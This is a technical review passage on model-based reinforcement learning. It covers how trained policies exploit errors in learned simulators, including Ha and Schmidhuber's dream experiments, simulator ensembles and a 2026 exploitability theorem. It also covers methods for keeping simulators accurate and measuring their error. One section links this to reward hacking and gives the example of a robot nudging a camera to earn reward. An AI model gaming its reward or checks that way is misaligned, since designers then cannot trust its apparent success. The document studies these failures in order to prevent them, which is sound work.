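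In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. When a fireball started to form, the agent moved in a way that extinguished it. No movement has this effect in the actual game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually reach states unlike those in the training data, where the simulator is wrong.

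"World Models" also notes that the policy had unusual access to the simulator. A player of the real game sees only the screen, but this policy could read the hidden state that the network used to predict the fireballs, and its actions changed that state. Training could therefore find movements that put the hidden state into a condition where the network predicted no attack. Withholding the hidden state might have made this harder, but access to it can also improve performance. In the car-racing game, linear policies scored 906 on average with the hidden state and 632 without it.

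To remedy this, they made the dream more random. The network predicts a mixture of several possible next codes, and the temperature setting, $\tau$, controls how randomly the program draws from it. At 1, the program draws from the distribution as the network learned it. At lower values it mostly picks the most likely option, and at higher values it picks unlikely options more often. The table gives the mean and spread of the scores in the dream and over 100 real games. The conference version of the study, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), reports the same scores.

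| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game | Dream minus real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 | – |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 | – |

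At the lowest temperature, the agent survived almost the full minute in the dream but less than six seconds in the real game, slightly worse than acting at random. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that with so little randomness, the network never switched to the outcome in which a monster fires, whatever the agent did. Nearly every policy got a perfect score in the dream, so there was no basis for selecting one over another, and the agent learned nothing. The result at a temperature of 1, where the agent scored 1,145 in the dream and 868 in the real game, is better evidence that selection favoured policies that the simulator overrated.

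Randomness brought the fireballs back, because the program now sometimes drew the option in which a monster fires. It also made precise tricks unreliable, because a sequence of movements that keeps the network's memory in one odd condition works only if each predicted state comes out as expected. Dodging a fireball with some room to spare still works when the fireball's path varies. At a temperature of 1.15, the dream was harder than the game, and the agent did better in the game than in training.

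Too much randomness made the dream poor for training. Imagined fireballs moved unpredictably and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason, so its score depended less on what it did. At a randomness setting of 1.30, the real score fell to 753, barely enough to solve the task. The agent also played more cautiously, and its scores had a spread of 139 steps instead of 556, which an operator of an expensive machine might prefer.

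Ha and Schmidhuber could not have found the best temperature from the dream scores, because the highest dream scores came with the worst real results. They needed 100 real games at each setting. That many trials is practical in a computer game, but failing most of them may destroy a robot.

More randomness would not have fixed every flaw. If a simulator extends the tabletop past its edge, shifting the imagined cup by a random centimetre at each step still leaves it on a table that isn't there. Noise helps with errors that depend on an exact sequence of states, and with outcomes the simulator has learned but rarely produces, but it cannot add an event that is missing from the recordings.

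### Overfitting a single simulator

Ha and Schmidhuber fitted their simulator once, whereas Kurutach and colleagues alternated between collecting data, fitting the simulator and improving the policy, so they could see imagined and real performance diverge during training. Their "real" environments were six tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which robots swim, hop, run or walk. In most tasks, each round added 3,000 time steps of MuJoCo experience, while a single policy update used 50,000 imagined steps. The reward function was known exactly, so any false success had to come from errors in the predicted movements.

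In Swimmer, with only one learned simulator, the imagined return rose by the end of each round of policy training while the real return fell. Kurutach and colleagues regard this as a form of overfitting but argue that the usual precautions don't suffice. They had already held out a third of the data and stopped fitting the simulator once its error on that third stopped falling. This check measures how well the simulator predicts for states like those in the recordings, but policy training moves the agent towards states where data are scarce. They also tried stopping policy training early, based on imagined returns from held-out starting states. This helped only partly, because the same simulator calculated those returns and tended to make the same errors.

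To remedy this, Kurutach and colleagues used an ensemble of models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they saw the data. At every imagined step, the program picked one model at random to predict the next state. After every five policy updates, it tested the new policy in each model, and training continued as long as the policy had improved in at least 70% of them. They compared ensembles of 1, 5, 10 and 20 models and found that performance improved as the number of models grew. The gains were especially noticeable for two of the harder robots, HalfCheetah and Ant.

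How the program combined the predictions also mattered. When it used the mean or median of five models, the policy for HalfCheetah began to get worse again late in training. The average is in effect a new simulator with its own errors, and a policy can overfit to it. Using one randomly chosen model for a whole rollout also left room for overfitting. Switching models at every step was the most reliable method, probably for much the same reason that randomness helped in the dream. A trick that depends on one model's mistake stops working when another model makes the next prediction, unless all the models make the same mistake.

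One result shows that false success can be useful. Kurutach and colleagues tried ending each round of policy training as soon as the real return stopped improving, which an engineer would not normally know. This rule was not the best one because it kept the agent from exploring, so the next simulator learned from poorer data. A policy that goes where the simulator is wrong at least collects the data needed to correct it, as long as the agent can fail there safely.

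### Reversed rankings

These experiments leave open whether a sufficiently good simulator would be safe from exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers in Edinburgh and at Stanford, answers with a formal definition. A simulator is exploitable, for a given task and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

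The first policy is really better, but the simulator ranks the second one higher. The definition depends on the order of the returns, whereas the simulation lemma concerns their size. The definition therefore doesn't cover false confidence that leads to no bad choice. A simulator that overrates every policy by 50 points is not exploitable in this sense, because it still ranks them correctly. The simulator in the example with 1,000 equal policies isn't exploitable either. Its winner looks 32 points too good, but no policy there is really better than another.

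The main theorem excludes two cases. In the first, every policy gets the same return, either in reality or in the simulator, so the two can't rank any pair of policies in opposite orders. The dream in which no monster ever fires is close to this case. In the second, the simulator ranks all policies exactly as reality does. Any other simulator is exploitable if the set of policies contains an open subset, meaning that it includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that one's.

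The proof compares the directions in which the real and imagined returns rise fastest at each policy, $\nabla J$ and $\nabla \hat J$. If these directions differ at some policy, there is a direction $v$ that raises the imagined return and lowers the real one. Small steps forwards and backwards along $v$ then give two policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. This can fail only if the two directions agree at every policy in the open subset. But the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement in a small region forces agreement everywhere. The simulator would then rank all policies correctly, which is one of the excluded cases.

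The theorem still holds when the agent is limited to the set of all policies whose return is within some small margin of the best. It also holds for the set of policies that choose nearly the same action every time, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction.

We can infer little about training from the theorem, as a small example shows. Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradient of the real return is $(1, 0)$ while the gradient of the imagined return is $(1, 0.1)$. These directions are less than six degrees apart, but the simulator is still exploitable, because a step of $(-0.05, 1)$ lowers the real return by 0.05 and raises the imagined return by 0.05. Gradient training would instead follow $(1, 0.1)$ and achieve 99.5% of the greatest real improvement possible for a step of the same length. Following the imagined gradient makes the policy worse only when the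 two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart.

The paper illustrates this with a task that has three states and two actions, in which a single number $\theta$ sets how often the policy chooses the first action. The real return rises steadily with $\theta$. In one faulty simulator, the imagined return falls until $\theta$ reaches about 0.3 and then rises. Gradient training that starts at 0.5 would therefore go to $\theta = 1$, the best real policy, while training that starts at 0.1 would go to 0, the worst. In another simulator, the imagined return falls throughout, so training would lead to the worst policy from any starting point. Both simulators count as exploitable under the theorem, as does any very accurate simulator that ranks even one pair of policies wrongly. The theorem does not estimate how often training will encounter a harmful reversal, and an engineer cannot infer from it that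 a particular policy is bad.

The reversals may also be too small to matter, a limitation the paper acknowledges. It therefore defines a stricter condition, in which one policy's return must be higher by more than a chosen amount $\varepsilon$ in reality and the other's must be higher by more than $\varepsilon$ in the simulator. It then derives an effective horizon short enough to rule out these larger reversals. In the three-state task, where no return can exceed 10, the largest reversals are about 0.3 in the first simulator and 2 in the second. The results are also limited to finite numbers of states and actions, whereas a cup's position and a fingertip's velocity vary continuously.

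Comparing a few finished policies is safer, because a finite set contains no open subset. The simulator can reverse the ranking of two policies only if its errors on them add up to more than the difference between their real returns. If all the real returns are at least ten points apart and the simulator is always off by less than five, it ranks every pair correctly. The paper gives no general condition for finite sets.

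### The same problem with a wrong reward

The definition copies one that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing what the designer wanted. In reward hacking, the dynamics are right but the reward function is wrong. If a camera measures how close the cup is to the edge, the robot might learn to nudge the camera. In model exploitation, the reward may be exactly what the designer wants, but the simulator wrongly predicts that the robot will earn it.

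Skalse and colleagues had already proved that reward hacking is unavoidable on rich sets of policies. Their proof does not carry over to simulators, because a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards but depends on the transition probabilities in a more complicated way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reasons about the returns directly, so its theorem covers both reward hacking and the exploitation of simulator errors.

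The paper also shows that any case of exploitation can be restated as reward hacking. If the simulator wrongly ranks $\pi'$ above $\pi$, one can keep the dynamics correct and get the same ranking from an invented reward that favors the states and actions $\pi'$ visits more often than $\pi$. The link is fairly loose, since this reward depends only on where the two policies go in the real environment and not on what the simulator got wrong. Reward hacking can't always be restated as exploitation. If the reward depends only on the action, say one point for each push to the left, a wrong reward for pushing right can reverse the ranking of two policies, but no error about the cup's movement can.

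### A task where the predictions held up

An exploitable simulator does not necessarily lead to false success in practice, and Spieler and Behnke tested whether theirs did. Their method, Dream-MPC, is a form of model-predictive control. A trained policy proposes a sequence of actions, and the program makes five slightly different versions of it and improves each by gradient ascent through the simulator. This kind of optimisation should find the simulator's errors most directly. To test for exploitation, they built Dream-MPC into Dreamer and left out the penalty for uncertain predictions that they use elsewhere.

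The task was Acrobot Swingup, in which an agent must swing up a chaotic two-part pendulum. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, predicted and actual returns differed only slightly. Spieler and Behnke take this to mean that the policy may not have exploited the simulator. They suggest that the planning horizon, 15 steps in this version, was probably short enough, and that replanning after every step may have made up for some of the errors.

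The planner may also have helped by optimising so little, taking only one gradient step on each of the five sequences. Elsewhere in the paper, Spieler and Behnke suggest that staying close to the policy's own actions makes unfamiliar predictions less likely. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Dreamer had trained the policy itself on imagined rollouts from the same simulator.

Agreement on this task is also only moderate evidence. In the main comparison, the Dreamer version averaged 147 out of a possible 1,000 points on Acrobot Swingup. The simulator evidently did not predict success that the agent failed to achieve, but a low return may be easy to predict when the agent rarely earns any reward. Spieler and Behnke caution that the simulators for other tasks might be less accurate.

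Spieler and Behnke found less favourable results on Dog Run, where the agent controls a simulated dog through 38 action values. They examined TD-MPC2, which also plans with a learned simulator and adds a learned estimate of the return beyond the planning horizon. This estimate was too high early in training and too low by the end. The early overestimate fits the idea that optimisation favours optimistic errors, but the later underestimate does not, and they conclude that the causes may be more complex than a steady bias towards optimism.

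## Training a simulator to stay accurate on its own predictions

Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues point out in *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification* that people fit learned simulators to recorded states, one step at a time, but then run them on their own predictions. Some of these predictions are states that could never occur in the real environment, which *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* calls "fake" inputs. For example, a simulator might predict a cup three millimetres inside the tabletop. No recording shows what happens after such a state, so ordinary training barely constrains the simulator's next prediction.

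An engineer can train the simulator on such inputs, or can avoid feeding predictions back at all.

### Corrected training pairs

Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, borrow an idea from imitation learning, where a learner copies a demonstrator. Here the recordings act as the demonstrator. Whenever the simulator strays, the recording supplies the state it should have reached next. Their method, Data as Demonstrator, works like this:

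1. Fit the simulator to the recorded transitions as usual.
2. Start it at the first state of each recording and roll it out alongside the recording, with the same actions if there are any.
3. At every step, pair the imagined state with the next recorded state, and add the pair to the training data.
4. Refit the simulator to the enlarged data and repeat.

Suppose each push really moves the cup 10 millimetres, but the simulator moves it only 9.5.

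| Pushes so far | Recorded position (mm) | Imagined position (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 109.5 |
| 2 | 120 | 119 |
| 3 | 130 | 128.5 |

The ordinary training pair for the second push has an input of 110 millimetres and a target of 120. The corrected pair keeps the target but changes the input to 109.5, so the simulator has to learn a movement of 10.5 millimetres. A simulator that reproduced this pair exactly would be back on the recorded path after two pushes instead of a millimetre behind. Corrected pairs teach the simulator to shrink the errors it typically makes, which lowers its own $L$ in the growth recursion along the directions of those errors.

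But the corrected pair doesn't describe how a real cup moves. A real cup at 109.5 millimetres would end up at 119.5, not 120. If the recordings also contain a cup at 109.5, the simulator has two conflicting targets and has to compromise between them. This compromise can help a simulator that is bound to make errors but harm one that could have learned the true movement.

Venkatraman and colleagues report significantly better multi-step predictions than ordinary training gives, for both dynamic systems and video textures. The method does not depend on neural networks; Venkatraman's doctoral thesis, *Training Strategies for Time Series*, reports better predictions with random forests and kernel regressors too. *Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control* (Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to systems with actions and used the resulting simulators to design controllers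 for simulated benchmarks and physical robots.

### A guarantee, and a game that tests it

Hallucinated replay, a closely related method from 2014, runs the simulator and the environment in parallel and produces pairs of the same form. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, restates a guarantee for it from 2017. Let $z_t$ be the imagined state, $s_t$ the real state at the same step, $M$ the largest possible reward and $T$ the rollout length. The simulator's average error in the value of the rollouts is then at most

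$$2M \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma^t \; \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \hat P(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The term in brackets is the probability that the simulator, starting from its own imagined state, misses the real next state. The corresponding bound for ordinary one-step errors uses predictions from real states and treats every step after the first miss as wrong. The bound above allows the simulator to recover. It is never larger than the ordinary bound, and is about a seventh of it with $\gamma = 0.9$, 20 steps, and the same probability of a miss at every step in both cases.

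Talvitie tested the method on Shooter, a small video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each shot and gains 10 for a hit, or 20 for a hit in the middle of a target. The simulator predicted each pixel from a patch of pixels in the previous frame. For each possible action, a planner ran 50 imagined rollouts of 20 random steps, then chose the action with the best average result.

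In one version of the game, the bullseyes moved from side to side. A single frame doesn't show which way they are moving, so the simulator could predict everything except the bullseyes. With ordinary training, the errors spread from the bullseyes through the rest of the picture, and planning failed. Training on corrected pairs kept the rollouts stable enough for the planner to do much better. As in the cup example, though, corrected pairs made the results slightly worse in the original game, where the simulator could learn every pixel perfectly. Talvitie attributes this to noisier training data.

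These tests also corrected the simulator only near the start of each rollout. For the first ten rounds, it trained only on the first pair of each rollout, whose input is a real state. After that, it trained on the first two pairs, so no input was more than one predicted step away from a real state. The full guarantee requires a separate simulator for each step of the rollout and an environment that the engineer can reset to chosen states. Such resets are easy in a game, but when the task involves a real cup on a table, someone has to put the cup back.

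### When the correction is wrong

Suppose a push near the edge knocks the cup to the floor half of the time, and the simulator is perfect, so it knocks the imagined cup to the floor equally often. The two outcomes are independent, so in a quarter of the rollouts the imagined cup is on the floor while the recorded cup is still on the table. In those rollouts, the corrected pair has a cup on the floor as its input and a cup on the table as its target.

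Half of the corrected pairs that start with a cup on the floor have a cup on the table as their target. A simulator trained on them learns that a fallen cup has a 50% chance of being back on the table one step later. If it predicts a single average state, it will show the cup hovering halfway between the floor and the table. Either way, the training has made a perfect simulator inaccurate, and a policy trained in it would learn that fallen objects often return to where they were.

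The guarantee therefore assumes a deterministic environment. It also assumes that the rollout policy is blind, choosing actions without looking at the state. Otherwise the actions contain information about the real state. If the arm pushes hard only when the real cup is far from the edge, the simulator can learn to treat a hard push as a sign that the cup is safe, even when the imagined cup is about to fall. In an imagined rollout the policy sees only the imagined cup, so a hard push no longer indicates where the real cup is.

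Talvitie argues that both assumptions are less restrictive than they look. Planners most often use random rollouts, which are blind, and many environments that look random are deterministic but too complicated for the simulator. The first argument does not apply to training a policy in imagination, because a useful policy has to look at the state. Corrected pairs may still work in that case, but the guarantee does not cover it.

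### Rewards for states that cannot exist

A learned simulator can predict impossible states, such as a cup three millimetres inside a tabletop. The true reward function only has to be right for states that can occur, so two reward functions can agree on every real state and still score the sunken cup completely differently. Even an engineer who knows the reward function exactly can therefore get misleading rewards in imagined rollouts.

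Talvitie demonstrated this with another version of Shooter, in which the simulator predicted each pixel from a smaller patch and could not draw the explosions correctly. The "perfect" reward function, as someone who knows the rules would write it, checks for an explosion of the right shape. In imagined rollouts, hitting a target produced a flawed explosion and earned no reward, so the planner failed even when the simulator had trained on corrected pairs. A reward model trained only on real frames also did poorly.

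The remedy is to train the reward model on another kind of corrected pair, in which the input is the imagined frame and the label is the reward that the real game gave at the same step. The model then learns that a misshapen explosion in the middle of a target is worth 20 points. With this reward model, the planner did about as well as with a perfect simulator, although the learned simulator still drew the explosions misshapen.

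A second bound explains why this can work. Under the same assumptions as before, the average error in value is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big|R(s_t, a_t) - \hat R(z_t, a_t)\big|\Big]$$

where $R$ is the real reward and $\hat R$ the learned one. The accuracy of the predicted states doesn't appear at all. In principle, a simulator whose states have nothing to do with the real environment could be good enough for planning if its rewards came out right. Talvitie cautions that reward sequences may be much harder to learn than state sequences, especially when rewards are rare. A reward model of this kind also fits one flawed simulator. If the engineer retrains the simulator and its flaws change, the reward model may need retraining as well.

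### Penalising errors several steps ahead

Data as Demonstrator takes the imagined state as given. It changes how the simulator continues from 109.5 millimetres, but not the earlier prediction that put the cup there. A multi-step loss corrects both. Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, roll the simulator out for $h$ steps from a recorded state and minimise a weighted sum of the errors along the way:

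$$\sum_{j=1}^{h} \alpha_j \left\|\hat s_{t+j} - s_{t+j}\right\|^2, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{h} \alpha_j = 1$$

Training backpropagates through the whole chain of predictions, so an error at the third step also changes how the simulator makes its first two.

Fitting a simulator to readings several steps ahead can help when measurements are noisy. Suppose a displacement starts at exactly 1 and shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step, and the sensor reads 0.1 too high. From the next reading, 1.0, an engineer would estimate a factor of 1.0, an error of 0.1. From the reading after two steps, 0.91, the estimate is $\sqrt{0.91} \approx 0.954$, an error of only about 0.05, because taking the root roughly halves the effect of the noise. If the system damps displacements strongly, the two-step estimate is worse. With a true factor of 0.3, the same sensor error shifts it by about 0.14, compared with 0.1 for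 the one-step estimate.

Earlier work usually gave all the steps equal weight and found benefits only for short horizons. Benechehab and colleagues multiplied the weight by a constant factor $\beta$ at each step and searched for the best value. They used eight datasets from three simulated tasks (Cartpole swing-up, Swimmer and HalfCheetah) and added sensor noise of up to 5% of each variable's range. For ten-step losses, the best $\beta$ averaged around 0.5. At 0.46, the average without noise, the first step gets 54% of the weight and the first three get 90%, so the ten-step loss effectively covered only about three steps.

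When there was noise, this training clearly improved predictions over the next 50 steps on most of the datasets, but it hardly improved control. On one Cartpole dataset without noise, policies trained with an ordinary simulator had a return of nearly 700. Losses over two or four steps raised it only marginally, and the ten-step loss did not help. With 1% noise, policies were much worse with every simulator, and the weights that had given the best predictions brought no improvement. Choosing weights by the policy's actual return produced a marginal gain, but that isn't possible with only a fixed set of recordings.

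### Predicting the fifth step directly

A simulator can avoid building on its own errors by never taking its predictions as input. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* does this with a direct model made of $H$ separate functions. The first predicts the state after one action, the second after two, and so on, and each takes the starting state and the full sequence of actions as input. For example, when a policy is choosing a series of pushes to move a cup, the program predicts the cup's position after three pushes and gives it to the policy, which chooses the fourth. The program then discards that position and predicts the result of all four pushes from the original measurement. Prediction errors can still lead the policy to choose the wrong push, but the next prediction doesn't start from a predicted position.

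In the error bound for the one-step model over $H$ steps, an error at step $h$ counts $H - h$ times because it affects all the later rewards, while in the bound for the direct model each error counts once. Over eight steps, these counts add up to 28 for the one-step model and seven for the direct model, so the direct model's errors could be four times as large on average before it lost its advantage. They will usually be somewhat larger, because the eighth state is harder to predict than the first.

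In tests on Cart Pole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, rollouts of up to eight steps helped train a policy. Averaged over 100 runs, the direct model matched or beat the one-step model on all three. Training the direct model takes $H$ times as much computation, but its total running time was less than double the one-step model's because rollouts take the same amount of computation with either model. When the agent used the models to choose actions in Lunar Lander, they helped most in the middle of training. Early on the models were poor, and later the agent's value estimates were good enough without them.

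The difference can be large for images. Asadi, Misra and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Simple Approach to Multi-step Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained both kinds of model on 100 episodes of the Atari game Breakout. The one-step model predicted well for three frames, then quickly became inaccurate. After ten frames, it had lost the ball in every test example, while the direct model still placed the paddle correctly and sometimes the ball. This was a preliminary test of prediction, and no agent played the game with either model.

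### When direct prediction loses

The drawback of direct prediction is that it has to learn separately for each step what a one-step model learns once. In *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026) worked out when it is still worth using. They studied stable linear systems with random noise and compared three predictors that use only the latest measurement: a one-step model, a one-step model trained with a multi-step loss, and a direct model.

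If that measurement contains the full state, the one-step model has the lowest error for large datasets, the direct model has the highest, and the multi-step loss falls in between. The one-step model has fewer numbers to estimate, and noise from later steps does not enter its training targets. One example is a prediction five steps ahead, learned from 1,000 recorded transitions, in a system with one state variable, no actions and noise of variance 1. If displacements halve at each step, their formulas give an avoidable squared error of about 0.0001 for the one-step model and 0.0022 for the direct one. If displacements shrink by only 10% per step, the errors are 0.011 and 0.014. The noise itself adds a much larger, unavoidable error of 1.3 in the first system and 3.4 in the second.

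The order reverses when the measurements don't capture the full state. Suppose again that a displacement shrinks by 10% per step, but now sensor noise accounts for a fifth of the variance in the readings. The best one-step prediction multiplies a reading by $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, where the factor of 0.8 corrects for the noise. Applied five times, this gives a factor of 0.19. The best direct five-step prediction corrects for the noise only once, which gives $0.9^5 \times 0.8 = 0.47$. More data would not fix the rollout, because the one-step model is already optimal for a single step and the error comes from repeating its noise correction at every step.

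More recordings therefore reduce the extra error from predicting directly when the state is fully measured, but not the extra error from rolling out a one-step model when the state is partly hidden. The extra error from predicting directly does grow with the horizon and the number of actions. An engineer can also address the hidden state itself by giving the simulator a history of measurements, as the Robotic World Model does, so that it can infer velocities or filter out noise.

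Somalwar and colleagues also used the predictors to control a system, planning 20 steps ahead. In one example with a hidden variable and a noisy sensor, only the direct model's controller kept the system stable. When the full state was observable, the one-step model's control cost approached the optimum faster than that of the model trained with a multi-step loss. Better prediction did not always mean better control, since the direct model predicted worse than the multi-step-loss model but its control cost fell faster.

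The theory covers only linear systems, though a small test on a nonlinear one gave the same rankings for prediction. The theory does not contradict the results for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, where direct models did well even though the state was available, because it assumes that the one-step model could represent the dynamics perfectly. A neural network trained while the agent is still learning may be far from that.

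### Video simulators

Video models have the same mismatch because they generate each new frame from their own earlier frames, so a blurred edge in one frame becomes part of the input for the next. Many of these simulators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in stages until an image appears. This process allows a remedy that takes little extra compute.

GameNGen, a 2024 diffusion model that generates the game Doom in response to a player's inputs, uses that remedy. During training, its developers added random amounts of noise to the past frames and told the network how much they had added, so it learned to produce a clean next frame from damaged ones. Each training pair again has a flawed input and a real target, but creating it doesn't require a rollout. This method also avoids the problem with random environments. A noisy copy of a recorded frame still shows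 the same cup, standing or fallen, so the recorded next frame still follows from it.

However, random noise looks much more like grain or blur than like the simulator's own errors, which can include a sharp picture of a cup in the wrong place. Training a network to remove grain doesn't teach it to correct the cup's position.

Diffusion forcing, also from 2024, gives each frame in a training sequence its own noise level, so a single model learns to predict from clean, partly noisy and almost erased frames. Self forcing, from 2025, returns to training on actual rollouts, in which the model generates a video from its own earlier frames. The loss compares the distribution of these videos with a target distribution instead of comparing each frame with one recording. This allows a generated cup to fall when the recorded one did not, as long as cups fall about as often as they do in the target distribution.

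GameNGen and self forcing evaluated their generated video with measures of image quality and human viewers. Such tests can show that a picture stays sharp for longer, but not that a policy trained on the video would work. Dreamer 4, a 2025 successor to the Dreamer systems, tested a policy directly. It combines diffusion forcing with a technique that needs only a few denoising stages per frame. Dreamer 4 trained the policy in imagined rollouts from recorded Minecraft play, then tested it in the actual game, where it managed to collect diamonds, a task that takes a long chain of steps. Because other parts of the system also contributed, including the policy's earlier training to imitate human players, the result does not show how much the training on noisy frames helped.

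## Measuring and estimating the simulator's error

An engineer can measure a rollout's error by comparing it with a recording of the real system, but only for the states and actions in the recording. A policy trained in the simulator will reach other states and take other actions, and the engineer can only estimate the error for those.

### The replay test

The basic measurement replays a recording inside the simulator:

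1. Set aside some recordings before fitting the simulator.
2. Start the simulator from a state in one of these recordings.
3. Run an imagined rollout with the recorded actions.
4. At each step, note the distance between the predicted and the recorded state.
5. Repeat this from many starting states and plot the error against the number of steps.
6. Add a second curve for the forecast that nothing changes, which simply repeats the starting state.

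Researchers call this an open-loop test because no measurement corrects the rollout along the way. *Rollback* (2026) applied it to a video simulator of a real robot that had to extract a block. The researchers replayed the actions from eight failed attempts five times each, in rollouts of 150 to 275 frames. The average error per pixel rose from 6.8 in the first quarter of a rollout to 11.8 in the last.

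Such numbers alone don't measure how much of the motion a simulator predicted, so the test needs the second curve. The imagined cup lags 20 millimetres behind the real one after 40 steps. If the real cup moved 10 millimetres per step, the forecast that nothing changes is off by 400 millimetres, and the simulator has removed 95% of that error. If the cup moved only one millimetre per step, the simulator has missed half of the movement.

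In *Prediction or Persistence?*, Maheshwari (2026) compared pretrained video models with a baseline that forecasts no change, which he obtained by switching off each model's predictor. In 27,000 trials with household video, a model had to pick the true continuation of a clip from eleven candidates. The predictor raised the share of correct choices by 29 percentage points for V-JEPA 2.1, but by only three to four points for V-JEPA 2. Most of V-JEPA 2's score therefore came from its image encoder and from how little the videos changed.

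Some simulators drift towards the constant forecast on their own. The base model in *RLVR-World* (2025), which predicts video of a robot arm, had a repetition rate of 48.6% when predicting several steps ahead. Rejecting the repetitive predictions lowered its squared error by a tenth.

Another control is to replay a recording with the actions from a different one. If the error hardly changes, the simulator is ignoring the actions. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), the wrong actions raised the squared pixel error by 62% to 102% on familiar kinds of data, but by only 20% to 26% on unfamiliar ones. The simulators may have used the actions less on unfamiliar data. The increase may also have been smaller because the error was already large, or because the substituted actions, which came from the same task, were fairly similar to the right ones. The researchers also measured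 the error from compressing and restoring the images, which was at most a small fraction of the total.

### Whose recordings, and which errors?

A replay test measures a simulator's error only on the recorded states, so the result depends on which policy made the recordings. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) tracked the accuracy of a fixed simulator of ScienceWorld, a text-based environment, while a policy was learning. At each state the policy reached, the researchers compared the simulator's predicted response to the policy's action with the actual response. The simulator predicted 81% of the responses exactly at first but only 68% later, because the policy had moved on to states where the simulator was less accurate. A simulator that the researchers kept retraining stayed at 84% to 86%.

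The best recordings for the test therefore come from the policy that the engineer wants to use, but she may not be allowed to run it yet. She can at least test the simulator on recordings from several older policies separately and see how much the error differs between them. Recordings of failed attempts are particularly useful, because a simulator trained only on competent behaviour may mispredict what happens when something goes wrong.

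States also contain quantities with different units, so an error of five millimetres in the cup's position can't simply be added to one of five millimetres per second in its speed. The usual solution is to divide each error by that quantity's standard deviation in the recordings. If the standard deviations are 100 millimetres for position and 50 millimetres per second for speed, the two errors become 0.05 and 0.1. They are now comparable, but the larger one isn't necessarily the one that matters more. If the cup stands four millimetres from the edge, the position error is more dangerous, so an engineer may prefer to divide each error by the largest one acceptable for the task.

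*Token-World* (2026) also scores errors by their consequences. It runs the policy on the predicted observation and on the real one, then compares the resulting actions. This ignores errors that don't affect the policy's choice, but it also ignores those that should affect it and don't, such as a person missing from the background.

Measuring error takes more care when a simulator predicts compressed codes, because the size of the error depends on the encoder. If an encoder gave every image the same code, a simulator could predict the codes perfectly, but its predictions would be useless. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) measures the gap between predicted and actual codes over a rollout, and *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) fits a straight line to such a gap over 50 steps. Two simulators in *Fast LeWorldModel* gave similar predictions at first and differed clearly only after about 20 steps, so a test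 that stopped earlier would have missed the difference.

Averages hide rare failures. If 99 replays end with an error of two millimetres and one with 200, the mean is about four millimetres, which describes none of them. The median and a high percentile describe the errors better, and the engineer should watch the worst replays one by one. The maximum alone is a poor basis for comparing simulators because it tends to grow with the number of replays.

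For contacts and falls, counting events is often better than measuring distances. A simulator that predicts a contact one step late may briefly have a large speed error and still get the outcome right, while one that is off by a millimetre may miss a fall. The engineer can measure the share of real falls that the simulator predicted (recall) and the share of predicted falls that happened (precision). In ScienceWorld, the retrained simulator reached 99% on both for commands that the environment rejected, but it predicted only 73% to 75% of the steps that ended an episode. The fixed simulator predicted about half of those steps. Rare events also need many examples, because a simulator that predicts all of 30 recorded falls could still plausibly miss one fall in ten.

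### Low loss, poor control

Even a carefully measured prediction error may be a poor guide to how well an agent will act. Suppose one simulator's predictions of where a pushed cup will stop are always wrong by 1 millimetre. A second simulator's predictions are wrong by 0.2 millimetres everywhere except near the edge of the table, where they are wrong by 20 millimetres. If one recorded push in a thousand happens near the edge, the mean squared errors are 1 and 0.44 square millimetres. The second simulator has the lower loss, but an agent that plans with it is more likely to push the cup off the table.

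Engineers train a simulator to make recorded transitions probable, then use it to choose actions with a high reward, although reward plays no part in its training. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and tested for it. They ran a planner with each of 1,000 simulators of Cart Pole and 2,400 of HalfCheetah, and compared the reward the planner earned with the simulator's log-likelihood, which measures how probable the simulator makes the recorded next states. Simulators with a higher likelihood on recordings of expert behaviour tended to produce higher rewards, but there was no clear trend for likelihood on recordings that covered the whole range of states and actions.

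These results depend on which states matter. An expert's recordings cover states that a good controller visits, so measuring the simulator's accuracy on them is of some use. But an average over all possible states mostly reflects accuracy in states that a good controller never visits.

The two objectives also diverged during the training of a single simulator. Lambert and colleagues fitted probabilistic networks to broad Cart Pole data and tested the controller after each pass through the data. The reward peaked and later fell, while the loss on held-out data was still slowly improving after 500 passes. An engineer who waited for the held-out loss to stop falling would have trained past the peak in reward.

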